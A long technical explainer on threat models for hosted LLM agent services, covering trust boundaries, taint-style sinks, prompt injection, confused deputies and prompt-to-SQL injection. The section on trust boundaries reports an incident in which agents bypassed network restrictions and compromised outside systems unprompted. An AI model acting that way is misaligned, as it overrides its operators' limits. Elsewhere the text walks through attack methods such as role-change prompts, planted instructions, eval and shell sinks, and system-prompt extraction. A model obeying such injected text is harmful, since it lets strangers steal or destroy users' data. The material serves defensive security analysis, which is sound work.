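# Threat models for hosted LLM agent services: how attackers compromise the host server and what they want from it

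## Hosted agent services and the ordinary client-server threat model

An agent service is a server application in which a large language model responds to text by choosing which of the server's own functions to call and filling in their arguments. The model predicts, piece by piece, how a given text continues, and it can produce a well-formed function call as part of that text. When a user types a question in ordinary language, the model picks a function that would help answer it, and the server's code runs it. Some of these functions execute code, read private data or change business records, and services on the public web take their text from strangers.

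An agent service is still a web service. Much of the reasoning security engineers have long used for web services also applies here, so the ordinary client-server case comes first.

### Clients, servers and boundaries

A client is a program, usually the user's browser or phone app, that sends messages called requests. A server is a program that receives requests and responds to them. A request typically specifies an operation and includes some data and a token identifying the user who sent it. The host server, or host, is the machine that runs the server's code, including the machine's files, secrets and network access. It may be a physical computer, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) or a container (an isolated group of programs that shares an operating system with other programs).

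Privilege is what the operating system, the database and the network allow a program to do. A web server's process can usually read its own configuration files, log in to a database with a stored password, and reach internal machines that outsiders cannot contact. The site's users have none of these privileges and benefit from them only through the operations the developer chose to offer.

A trust boundary is a line between two levels of privilege where the system must check data or requests, because the two sides do not deserve equal trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the lines between the public internet and a private network, between separate processes, and between virtual machines or containers. The system often needs to authenticate and authorize calls that cross a trust boundary. It may also need to validate data that crosses, and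 sometimes it should block the data entirely.

### What a threat model records

A threat model describes the system being defended, who attacks it, what the attackers can do, what they want, and what the model assumes or leaves out. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft, divides the work into five questions: what the system is, who uses it or is affected by it, what can go wrong and who would be harmed, what the response is and where it is documented, and whether the analysis is good enough for now. The guide is written for people who write web specifications, but its questions apply equally well to a running service.

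A few threat-modeling terms recur in arguments about agent security. An asset is anything of value to someone with a stake in the system, such as a password, a customer's file or the service's availability. An assumption is a condition that must hold for the model to be right. An actor or component is "out of scope" if the analysts decide not to examine it, and W3C insists that this is a decision about the analysis, not a defence. The W3C draft also recommends asking what threat appears if each assumption fails. Some assumptions that Microsoft lists deserve this test, including that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code and that every logged-in user means well.

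The draft also recommends drawing the flow of data first and adding the trust boundaries afterwards. If the finished diagram has no boundaries, either everything in it has the same privilege or the diagram is missing something. A boundary is easy to miss in diagrams of agent services, because they tend to show the model as one more box on the server's side.

### What defenders of a web service usually assume

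Defenders assume the client is hostile because the user controls his own device and can alter the program on it or write a new one that sends whatever he likes. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change a user's address. The official client sends the second only after the first has succeeded, and the server relies on that. An attacker can remove the login step from his copy of the client and send the address change on its own. The remedy is to repeat on the server every security check that the client makes. Client-side checks are still useful because they give honest users quick feedback, and because input that reaches the server when the client should have rejected it may indicate an attack.

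They also assume that the developer finished the server's code before the request arrived, so a request can only choose among existing operations and supply values for them. Many classic flaws in web software violate this assumption. In SQL injection, for instance, the developer's code inserts a user's text into a command written in SQL, the language of database queries, and an attacker can punctuate the text so that part of it runs as a command.

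The client-server threat model also assumes that deterministic code parses the input, which is why SQL injection has a dependable cure. The parser reads the same bytes the same way every time, and an engineer can inspect it to find out how. With a parameterised query, the application sends the command and the user's values to the database separately, and the database never interprets a value as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses how completely this works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He says SQL injection was widespread around 2010 but became rare on today's websites once better defaults had spread.

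Finally, the server checks permission on each request. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, distinguishes authentication (establishing who a user is) from authorization (establishing whether the user may do what they request). In its example, a logged-in bank customer opens a list of transactions at a web address ending in account number 901, then changes the number to 523. If the server checks only that the customer is logged in, it shows them a stranger's transactions. The server therefore has to check permission for the particular account as well as the type of page, and it has to do so on every request because an attacker can exploit a single missed check.

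### One request, in four steps

*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, simplifies an agent service to a short cycle, using the example of a user who wants to know what 1+1 is.

1. The user's text arrives at the server in an ordinary web request.
2. The server adds its own instructions, known as the system prompt, and sends both to the model. The system prompt tells the model what the service is for and in what format to reply.
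3. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it names a function called "calc" and gives "1+1" as the argument, in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values.
4. The server parses the tool call, looks up the function with that name and runs it. The answer goes back to the user.

In step 2, the developer tells the model which functions exist by supplying a name, a description and a list of arguments for each. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message as text, where they take up part of the model's limited input and the developer pays for them like any other text. The model receives the user's question, the developer's rules and the function definitions as one long text.

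In most services, this cycle repeats. The server appends the function's output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which either writes a final answer or outputs another function call. One user message can therefore trigger a long series of operations, in which each result influences the choice of the next operation. If one of those results is a web page or an email, the model's input then includes both the user's question and text written by someone who never contacted the service.

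Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." It emits a request, and ordinary software performs the operation. In the most common arrangement, that software is the developer's own code on the developer's own host, and the model receives only the function's description and the result. But Anthropic runs a few functions, including web search and code execution, on its own machines, so harmful code sent to its code execution tool would run there and not on the developer's host. A threat model therefore has to record whose machine runs each function.

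Anthropic calls a function "client-executed" when the application runs it, because the application is a client of the model provider. But the application is the server to its own users, so "client-executed" code runs on the host with the host's privileges, not in the user's browser.

The model often runs at another company. *Web LLM attacks*, a tutorial from the security-testing software maker PortSwigger, notes that websites commonly rent models from specialised providers and describe their local functions to the models. Users reach the model only through the application's backend, according to *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024). In this arrangement, steering the model does not by itself give an attacker access to the host, because the model runs elsewhere and can only send back text. The host must also hold a key that identifies it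 to the provider, which an attacker may want to steal.

### Terms for what goes wrong

A tool is a function that the model can call and the server runs, such as a database query, a file write, or the "calc" function above.

A sink is an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its input. The standard example is running a string as program code, and another is running it as a shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Suppose the developer of "calc" passed its argument to Python's eval function, which treats any string as Python code. It would return 2 for "1+1", but it would also run "print(1)", which is harmless but goes beyond arithmetic.

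A taint-style vulnerability is a flaw that lets untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, called a sink, without adequate checking. The name comes from marking outside data as tainted and tracing it through the code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute such flaws in agents to developers who rely too heavily on the model's output and pass it to sinks without sanitizing it.

In remote code execution, an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine they reach over a network. The code normally runs with the privileges of the compromised program, so it can read whatever that program can read and connect wherever that program can connect.

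Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it and indirect if the attacker places it in content the model reads. In David C's example, a recruiting system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. Prompt injection and taint-style vulnerabilities often occur together, but they are different. A user who asks the careless calculator to evaluate "print(1)" reaches the sink without overriding any of the developer's instructions.

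A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone induces to misuse its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The term predates language models by decades. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy's explanation is that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permissions and its user's, and had no way to specify which it was using for each file.

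David C thinks this describes prompt injection better than the comparison with SQL injection does. A model processes instructions and data as a single run of text with no built-in division between them, so he calls it "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will find an equivalent of the parameterised query. Designers should therefore expect a successful injection to do as much damage as giving the attacker the tools directly. PortSwigger likewise advises treating every function the model can call as open to the public.

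### An example: a data-analysis service

A hypothetical company runs a public data-analysis service where anyone can open an account, upload a spreadsheet and ask questions about it. The company rents its model from a provider and gives it three tools. A Python tool runs code that the model writes, a database tool queries the company's database of accounts and saved results, and a web-fetching tool downloads the page at an address that the model supplies. In the simplest version, all three tools run as ordinary code on the host.

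| Part of the service | Where it runs | What it holds or can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The user's browser | That user's login and files |
| Web server and the three tools | The host | The model API key, the database password, every user's uploads, the network |
| Model | The provider's machines | The text that the service sends it |
| Database | A separate internal machine | All accounts and saved results |

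A customer asks for the average order value in March. The server combines her question with its instructions and the column names of her spreadsheet, and the model replies with a call to the Python tool containing a few lines of code. The server runs the code and sends the resulting number to the model, which writes a sentence reporting it to her.

The second and fourth lines of the table list the assets. The model API key is a secret that identifies the company to its provider, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues observe that a thief can use such a key to run requests at the owner's expense. An attacker with the database password can read, alter or delete the accounts and saved results. The uploads belong to people who are not part of the attacker's conversation and cannot notice it.

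Only some of the ordinary client-server assumptions hold for this service. The server must still treat the client as hostile, because an attacker can bypass the web page and send any text. The code the server runs is no longer fixed, because the Python tool is designed to run programs that had not been written when the request arrived. Parsing is deterministic only in step 4, where the server reads the JSON. A model produces that JSON from the customer's sentence, and an engineer cannot work out from the sentence alone which call the model will produce. Published threat models differ on whether the model belongs inside or outside the trust boundary.

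The effect on permission checks is less obvious. The web server can confirm on every request that the customer has logged in, but the database tool connects with the company's password, so the database can't distinguish one customer from another. It will return another customer's results unless the tool's own code restricts each query to the data of the person who asked. The tool is in the same position as the compiler at Tymshare, except that a language model writes the query where a user supplied the file name.

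## What published threat models assume about the attacker

The client-server threat model starts by assuming that the client is hostile. Defenders of an agent service need to widen this assumption because the service acts not only on what the sender of a request writes, as an ordinary web server does, but also on web pages, emails and files whose authors may never have contacted it.

The assumption that the developer finished the server's code in advance is only partly true for agents. Each tool is finished code, but the sequence of tool calls is not written in advance. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for restricting agents while they run, describes how the model generates that sequence during the conversation from the user's request and the tools' output. The developer therefore can't list everything the agent might do.

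The assumption of deterministic parsing also fails, because a model reads the text first. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainFuzzer* that the sequence of tool calls can vary from run to run even when the inputs are similar.

Permission checks have to move from the customer's request, which the web server checks, to the tool call, which can do harm and which the customer did not write. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools the model can call. Per-call authorization determines whether the user may make a particular call with particular values in the current session. A refund tool that accepts any well-formed amount and account number has capability gating but no per-call authorization.

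These changes arise because text written by an outsider now helps determine which server function runs and with what arguments. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found an open-source agent with three search tools, one of which checked permissions. Their test prompt asked for a search with permission checks and supplied a search string containing "print(1)". The mention of permissions led the model to choose the permission-checking tool and give it the search string, part of which the tool passed to Python's eval function. Developers of ordinary websites write operations for strangers to call, but tool developers often expect input from a cooperative model.

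### Attacker positions

An attacker's chances depend on what they control, what they see after each attempt and how often they can try again.

| Position | Controls | Feedback | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | Prompts, if the service answers without a login | Answers, error messages, delays | Up to the server's limit per network address |
| Registered user | Prompts, uploads, saved history | The same, plus output files and sometimes the tool calls | Up to the account's quota, times the number of accounts |
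| Author of content the agent reads | A web page, email or file | Usually none, unless the agent sends something back | One each time an agent reads the content |
| Another customer on the same host | Their own session and any shared files, caches or memory | Their own results and whatever leaks from other sessions | The same as a registered user |
| Tool supplier | The tool's description and results, and its code | The arguments of every call to the tool | Every conversation that includes the tool |
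| Network attacker | Every byte sent to an open port | The server's raw responses | As many as the network allows |

The first two positions require less skill than they would on an ordinary website. Liu, Deng and colleagues note that the attacker's input is ordinary language, so someone who knows little about computer security can attempt remote code execution. Success may take repeated attempts. Wu and colleagues raised the share of tool sequences they could trigger from 27% to 95% by revising prompts automatically, but their method relied on records of each tool call, which a visitor to a public website may not see.

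*CAITLYN* (2026), a system that generates defences against injection, assumes an adversary who does see such records and improves with practice. An attacker can succeed with much less information. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), David Brauchler, a technical director at the security firm NCC Group, describes a service that reads a joke and returns only "funny" or "unfunny". The attacker submits a joke containing an instruction to answer "funny" if the model's hidden instructions begin with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. Each reply halves the remaining possibilities, and the attacker can repeat a question to compensate for the model's mistakes.

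Limiting requests does not necessarily stop an attacker from rehearsing. Brauchler points out that if the service uses a publicly downloadable model, an attacker who can guess the service's instructions can build a copy and rehearse on it without alerting anyone. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks, but rehearsing on a copy produces no failed calls on the host. An attacker who writes a web page for the agent to read gets little or no feedback. If the service is open to the public, though, that attacker can also open an account, ask the agent to read the page and watch what happens.

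Customers who share a host can affect each other without any flaw in the operating system. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that stores one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another user. The paper adds that benchmarks usually miss this kind of leak because they reset the agent between tasks.

*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats every outside supplier of tools and data as untrustworthy, including MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A supplier whose code runs on the host doesn't need to mislead the model to attack the host.

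Which attacker positions matter depends on the service's design. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, highlights design choices such as where prompts come from, what resources the model can reach and whether customers share infrastructure.

### Five threat models compared

The tools LLMSmith, AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP search for vulnerabilities in agent software. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines MCP servers for three kinds of flaw. In command injection, an argument becomes part of a shell command. In server-side request forgery, the attacker makes the server send network requests to addresses the attacker chooses, often internal ones. In path traversal, the attacker names a file outside the folder the developer intended. Mellafe Zuvic audits agent frameworks for missing permission checks and proposes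 a check of his own.

| Study | Attacker | Access | Goal | Assumptions | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith (Liu, Deng and colleagues) | Remote user of an application | Prompts | Run code on the server, perhaps with higher privileges | The attacker can steer the model, and the server runs its code without adequate checks | None stated |
| AgentFuzz (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) | Malicious user, remote or on the same device | Normal use of the agent | Control a sink and gain unauthorized privileges | Benign agents and developers, uncompromised environment | By implication, malicious developers and already compromised hosts |
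| ChainFuzzer (Wu and colleagues) | Malicious user or source of untrusted content | Prompts, web pages, files, database records | Reach a sink through a series of tools | The attacker cannot change the agent's code or tools | Attacks that need model weights, developer secrets or privileges beyond those of the tools |
| VIPER-MCP (Sun and colleagues) | Anyone who influences text the agent processes | Chat prompts and other text, with no direct calls to the MCP server | Exploit one of the three flaws above | The MCP server sits behind an agent and does not face the internet | Authentication, deployment configuration, code outside the tools, tools designed to run commands |
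| *Capability Gates* (Mellafe Zuvic) | Author of content the agent reads | Documents, web pages, emails, earlier tool results | A harmful tool call, such as a redirected payment | Injection succeeds, but the attacker cannot change the framework, tools or policy | Detecting a poisoned model, text returned to users |

Sun and colleagues exclude tools designed to run commands, so they would regard a call to the data-analysis service's Python tool as expected behaviour. Liu, Deng and colleagues would regard unrestricted execution of model-written code as the vulnerability itself. The two studies' vulnerability counts therefore measure different things.

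Sun and colleagues look for errors that a maintainer can fix. In bytebot, an agent that operates a computer, they found a file-writing tool that inserts the requested path into a shell command run with administrator rights. A company could fix every error of this kind and still leave its host open to attack through a Python tool that works as intended.

AgentFuzz assumes that developers are benign, which suits a study of accidental flaws but excludes malicious tool suppliers. Sun and colleagues describe marketplaces that list thousands of MCP servers written by volunteers. A company that installs one of these servers should check who wrote it before adopting AgentFuzz's assumption.

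In all five studies, the attacker works through text that a model reads. None covers a network attacker who calls a tool's server directly, and Sun and colleagues explicitly rule that attacker out. Anyone who adopts this exclusion should confirm that outsiders cannot connect to the MCP server.

None of the five threat models limits the number of attempts either. Mellafe Zuvic's evaluation is clearer because it sets a limit of 40 rounds. He told the attacking model the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, and his check blocked them all. He presents this as evidence only about this attacker under this limit.

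### Inside or outside the trust boundary

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, places the model outside the trust boundary, even though an agent service cannot work without it. It compares the service to an operating system, which runs programs it does not trust. The service may depend on the model to be useful without depending on it for security.

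Security would then depend on the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In this paper, these parts include the operating system, the sandbox (which limits what a program can reach), a written policy, and a reference monitor, software that checks every requested action against the policy before the action happens.

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that rely on making a model resist hostile input, first with image classifiers and then with language models. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Making the model deterministic would not solve this, because the attacker can vary the input until the model gives the wrong answer.

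Mellafe Zuvic adds that a check outside the model works regardless of what caused a bad tool call. Injected text and a hidden backdoor in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can produce the same call, and the check blocks it in either case. *AGATE* (2026), a runtime defence, likewise ignores a model's statement that an action is safe or approved.

The policy is hard to write because an agent's users can ask for almost anything, whereas a phone app has a fixed purpose and its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumption about the model's reasoning, but it has to assume that the policy matches what the user wants, and its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. If a model writes the policy, the text that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the policy, as Mellafe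 Zuvic observes.

Partly for such reasons, other researchers trust the model to some degree. *What Guides the Agent?* assumes an agent that is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not intentionally work against its user but may mistake an instruction in a document for a legitimate one. *CAITLYN* includes the model in the trusted computing base. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of autonomous agents, does the same and puts attacks on the weights out of scope. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also lists the weights as trusted, but it treats the model as an untrusted author of code and requires the server to validate the model's output.

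The position in *SoK* is largely consistent, because tampering and authorization are separate questions. A company that rents a model from a reputable provider can reasonably assume that nobody has altered the weights, yet still refuse to let the model's output authorize anything, because that output depends on text the model has just read.

Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, makes partial trust more precise by proposing that a model be trusted exactly as much as its least trusted input. A model can have powerful tools while it has read only the developer's text, but the server withdraws them once a stranger's text enters the conversation. David C relays a similar rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Neither rule requires the model to recognize an attack, and both leave it more useful than permanent restrictions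 would.

Published threat models assume that a model is harmless until someone misleads it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation with some safeguards disabled, bypassed their network restrictions through a shared service. The agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. Because some safeguards were disabled, the incident is a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would do this. But a service that executes code needs to check tool calls anyway, and the same check can cover this case, so it is safer to treat the model's output as untrusted by default.

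### Formal definitions of an attack

A check on tool calls needs a definition of a bad call, and that definition can't rely on the wording of the call alone. Deleting a file may be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who asked for it.

Siu and colleagues therefore judge each action against its context, which includes the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory and the state of outside systems. The context also contains a list of authenticated sources and a set *R* of permissions. A pair (*a*, *b*) belongs to *R* if *a* may access or influence *b*. An action is secure if four conditions hold:

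1. Task alignment: the user's objective is permissible, and the agent's actions so far still serve it.
2. Action alignment: the new action serves the objective.
3. Source authorization: every source whose text acted as an instruction is authenticated, or the action serves the objective anyway.
4. Data isolation: for every source *s* of the data in a tool call and every destination *t*, the pair (*s*, *t*) is in *R*.

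In indirect prompt injection, an unauthenticated source supplies the instruction and the action does not serve the user's objective. A recipe website that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F does not meet this definition, because the instruction serves the user's objective. In direct prompt injection, an authenticated user asks for something that conflicts with the developer's instructions. A confused deputy arises when (user, target) is not in *R* but (agent, target) is, as with the data-analysis service's database tool.

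Condition 3 adds nothing to the combined definition, because it holds whenever an action serves the objective, and condition 2 already requires that. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe website that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They say the purchase serves the user's objective but violates source authorization, yet it would count as secure under their own formula. A service that wants to prevent such purchases needs a stricter rule, perhaps one that lets only the user choose a payment method.

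The conditions are also hard to apply, because that means determining which piece of text caused an action, and existing defences can only estimate this. Siu and colleagues present these functions as ideal requirements for judging a defence and don't claim that anyone can implement them perfectly.

### NCC Group's method

Brauchler's approach, Models-As-Threat-Actors, is informal. A team diagrams how data flows through its service, replaces every model in the diagram with an attacker and asks what that attacker could reach. The 2025 version adds a matrix with the sources of the model's input along one side and the consumers of its output along the other. Each cell records what could happen if an attacker controlled that source.

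For the data-analysis service, the sources include customers' questions, spreadsheets and fetched web pages, and the consumers include the three tools and the customer's browser. The cell that pairs web pages with the Python tool shows that a stranger's page could make code run on the host. If an attacker took the model's place, the database tool would return every account.

The method identifies the worst case but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also concentrates on risks that models introduce, so it can overlook a management page that an administrator left open to the internet. It also misses errors inside tools. For example, the source code of bytebot's file-writing tool shows that an attacker could run any command as administrator, but an analyst who read only the tool's description would conclude that the attacker could only write files.

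### STRIDE

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. They are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving evidence of who acted), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through the list for each part of the system or each trust boundary.

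Applying STRIDE to the data-analysis service reveals problems that are easy to miss when looking only at what the model can reach. One is a repudiation threat: because the database tool uses a shared password, the database's log cannot show which customer prompted a query. Under denial of service, the analyst considers what happens if one customer's Python program occupies the whole processor.

GTKlondike's *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* uses a generic example with three boundaries, which separate the model from outside text, server functions and private data. The boundary with outside text needs checks in both directions, because an attacker can use the model's output to attack the person who reads it. The analysis identifies seven vulnerabilities, but it ignores denial of service and assumes that the surrounding application has no ordinary flaws.

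How well the STRIDE checklist fits depends on what the agent does. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* describes an LLM travel agent that only looks up internal records. Replacing it with ordinary software would barely change the threats. If the agent also books flights through outside companies, it acts as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time. STRIDE then fits less well, because it relies on each part of a system having a defined role.

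*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, splits the category of tampering in two, because a check on text entering the model's prompt does not cover the argument the model produces afterwards.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three threat-modelling techniques and found that they covered prompt injection and data poisoning best. They covered compromised suppliers and excessive agency (giving a model more power than its task requires) weakly or not at all. NCC Group's method is good at finding excessive agency, so it makes sense to use it alongside STRIDE, but suppliers still need a separate review.

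### The attackers of the data-analysis service

Running code is not in itself an attack on this service, because the Python tool does that for every customer. The attack begins when the code, or any other tool call, reaches something beyond the customer's own data. The company should plan for these attackers:

- An account holder who writes prompts, uploads spreadsheets and sees the answers. Anyone can open an account, so this attacker includes the anonymous visitor, and more accounts mean more attempts.
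- The author of a web page or spreadsheet that an honest customer later gives to the agent. This person may get no feedback from the customer's session but can test the attack from an account of their own.
- A customer who wants other customers' uploads or saved results and may leave files on the shared host for their sessions to find.
- A network attacker who connects to the host's open ports and never sends the model any text.

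The company wrote all three tools, so a malicious tool supplier is out of scope until the company installs somebody else's MCP server. The company also assumes that its developers are honest, that the host is uncompromised at the start, that the software libraries it installs are clean and that the model provider has not tampered with the weights. If the provider has tampered with them, checks on the tool calls can still limit the damage, but a malicious developer or library could remove those checks.

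## How text sent to the service becomes an operation on the server

Most attackers of the data-analysis service can send it only text and files. Text does no harm until server code uses it to run a program, query a database, fetch a page or open a file. Security engineers call the place where an outsider's text enters the software the source, and the code that performs such an operation the sink. In an agent's taint-style vulnerabilities, the text usually passes through the model on its way from source to sink.

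### From a prompt to Python's eval

The agent with three search tools, described earlier, shows the whole route from submitted text to server operation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues published a simplified version of its code. The full search string in their prompt was "source_doc:print(1)".

1. The prompt arrives in a web request. A server that expects a date can reject anything else, but this one expects ordinary language, and the prompt is an ordinary sentence. The server could still check whether this user may use the search tools. The simplified code has no such check.
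2. The server forwards the prompt to the model, which returns the name of the permission-checking tool and the string "source_doc:print(1)". The model has copied the string from the prompt unchanged. The server doesn't record where the string came from, so later code has no reason to treat it as a stranger's words.
3. The server looks up the tool by name and runs it with the string as its argument. Nothing checks the string's form. A rule that allowed only "source_doc:" followed by letters and digits would have rejected this one because of its brackets.
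4. The tool tests whether the string contains "source_doc". It does, so the tool splits the string at the colon and passes the second half to eval, which prints the number 1. The test looks like validation, but it only selects which branch of the code to run. The tool needed a way to read the value without executing it.

A fix at step 4 is the most valuable of these because it works no matter who wrote the string or how the model handled it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues advise developers to avoid sinks that a task doesn't require. For example, a calculator can use numexpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions, instead of eval. Strictly limiting eval's input can also work. In the agent platform Bisheng, one call to eval accepts only certain numeric values, and the researchers judged it secure.

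The sink can also be outside the tools, in the code that reads the model's replies. In another popular agent, a component for evaluating finished tasks took whatever was between square brackets in the model's reply and passed it to eval. Some developers run their code execution tool in a separate container, but that doesn't protect against a sink outside the tool.

Attacker text can also take more than one message to reach a sink. The coding agent Devika stored the attacker's text after the first message, and the text reached a sink only during a second exchange in the same chat. A developer who tests each message separately would miss this route.

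### Six kinds of sink

AgentFuzz, the tool that Liu, Zhang and colleagues built, found 34 exploitable flaws in a set of 20 open-source agents. The table's last column groups them by sink. AgentFuzz did not test for file-path flaws, because its list of sinks contains no functions for opening files.

| Sink | What the model supplies | What the server does with it | Worst effect on the host | AgentFuzz flaws |
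|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | A program or expression | Runs it in an interpreter such as Python's | The attacker gains everything the service's process can read, change or contact | 13 |
| Shell command | A command, or a value that becomes part of one | Passes it to the operating system | The same as for generated code | 5 |
| SQL | A query, or a value that becomes part of one | Sends it to the database under the service's login | Theft or destruction of all data open to that login | 4 |
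| Server-side template | Text containing template expressions | Evaluates the expressions while producing a page or message | The same as for generated code | 2 |
| Outgoing request | A web address | Contacts that address from inside the network | The host relays the attacker's requests to internal services | 10 |
| File path | A file's name or location | Reads or writes the file | Theft of keys, or code execution if the host later runs the file | Not tested |

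The researchers exploited 20 of the 34 flaws without prompt injection, including all the SQL and outgoing-request flaws. This is probably because a request to run a query or fetch a page looks like normal use of the tool. Filters that look for attempts to override the developer's instructions would have little to detect in such requests.

**Shell commands.** *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Snyk reported in aws-mcp-server, an MCP server with a tool that runs Amazon's command-line program for managing its cloud services. The tool accepted a line in which a second command followed the Amazon one, and the shell ran both. Servers like this often run on a developer's own machine, where outsiders cannot contact them. An attacker could still reach the tool by hiding an instruction in a code file that the developer's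 AI assistant would read, which would lead the assistant to add the second command to a legitimate request.

**Templates.** A server-side template is a text with gaps, such as a form letter with a marker where the customer's name belongs. Template engines can also evaluate expressions inside the markers, so a marker containing 1+1 produces 2. This is dangerous when the server uses the model's reply as the template, because the engine then evaluates any expressions in the reply. AgentFuzz found two template flaws, both in AutoGPT, a widely used open-source agent. The one that Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe in detail allowed an attacker to take full control of the server. A safer design keeps the template fixed and inserts the model's text as a value.

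**Outgoing requests.** Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a deliberately vulnerable concert-ticket site called TicketOracle. Its assistant has one tool, which returns the contents of a given web address. The site's administrative interface accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, but the tool runs on that machine, so it can connect. An attacker who guesses a conventional internal address can therefore ask the assistant to fetch the list of users.

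Fetching an address can also change data. TicketOracle deletes a user when a program requests the right administrative address. In one scenario the server deletes the user but returns an empty response, so an assistant that reports finding nothing may still have done damage. Seven models differed widely in how readily they passed on such requests. The site was deliberately built without safeguards, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how common it is. The ten flaws AgentFuzz found in real agents are better evidence that developers make this mistake.

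**File paths.** Path traversal can expose a password if the tool reads files. If the tool writes files, the flaw can be as serious as running code, because the host may later execute a program or configuration file that the attacker has replaced. In CVE-2026-25592, for example, a flaw in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, the model could choose where on the host to save a downloaded file. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.)

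### Prompt-to-SQL injection

LangChain, a popular framework (a library of ready-made parts for building LLM services), offers a chatbot that answers questions from a company's database. LangChain sends the model the user's question and a description of the database's tables, and the model replies with an SQL query. LangChain extracts the query and runs it, then returns the results to the model, which writes an answer in plain language.

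For *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) built a small job-listing site on this design. The chatbot's database login gave it permission to read and change every table. The researchers ran each attack 20 times, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the chatbot's model.

With LangChain's standard instructions, an attacker could simply ask the model to delete the table of users, change records or list everyone's contact details. The model wrote the database queries to do this, and LangChain ran them every time.

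The researchers then added rules to the model's instructions. One prohibited any change to the database. A simple request to ignore the rule failed, but a prompt that told the model to act as a database assistant with unlimited powers succeeded in all 20 trials. Another rule restricted answers to the current user's own data. The attacker claimed to be a different user, and the model accepted the claim in every trial. Only the model enforced this rule, although the server had the logged-in user's identity.

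An attacker could also leave instructions in the database for the chatbot to read later. Anyone could post a job, and one posting contained an instruction to answer that there were no jobs. This worked every time on a chatbot limited to one query per question, and in 60% of trials on an agent that could run several. But agents were open to a more elaborate attack, in which a planted instruction made the agent replace a victim's email address with the attacker's and then run the victim's original query, so that the answer looked normal. The attacker could then use password recovery to take over the account.

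GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The design of the applications is more relevant. Pedro and colleagues hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that made sense to test. The code of some applications made certain attacks impossible. One application, dataherald, rejected every query that would change data. Another, Na2SQL, ran exactly one query per question, so a planted instruction could not trigger a second.

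Tools that detect SQL injection are little help here because they look for user text that has escaped from its place in the developer's query. In this design, the model writes the entire query and the result is valid SQL. A parameterised query likewise helps only if the developer writes it in advance and the model supplies just a value, such as a city or an order number.

Even then, the server has to check permission. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public shop chatbot that took an order number from the customer's message and looked it up without checking who owned the order. The order numbers were predictable, and the chatbot gave out strangers' email addresses and shipping details. This is the same mistake as in OWASP's bank example, except that the attacker changes a number in a sentence instead of in a web address.

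Pedro and colleagues propose rewriting the model's query before it runs. If user 5 is logged in, the server replaces each mention of the users table with a smaller query that selects only user 5's row. A request for every email address then returns only user 5's address. The data-analysis service could use this method to keep customers out of each other's saved results, even though its database tool connects with a single password. It would also need to reject queries that change data.

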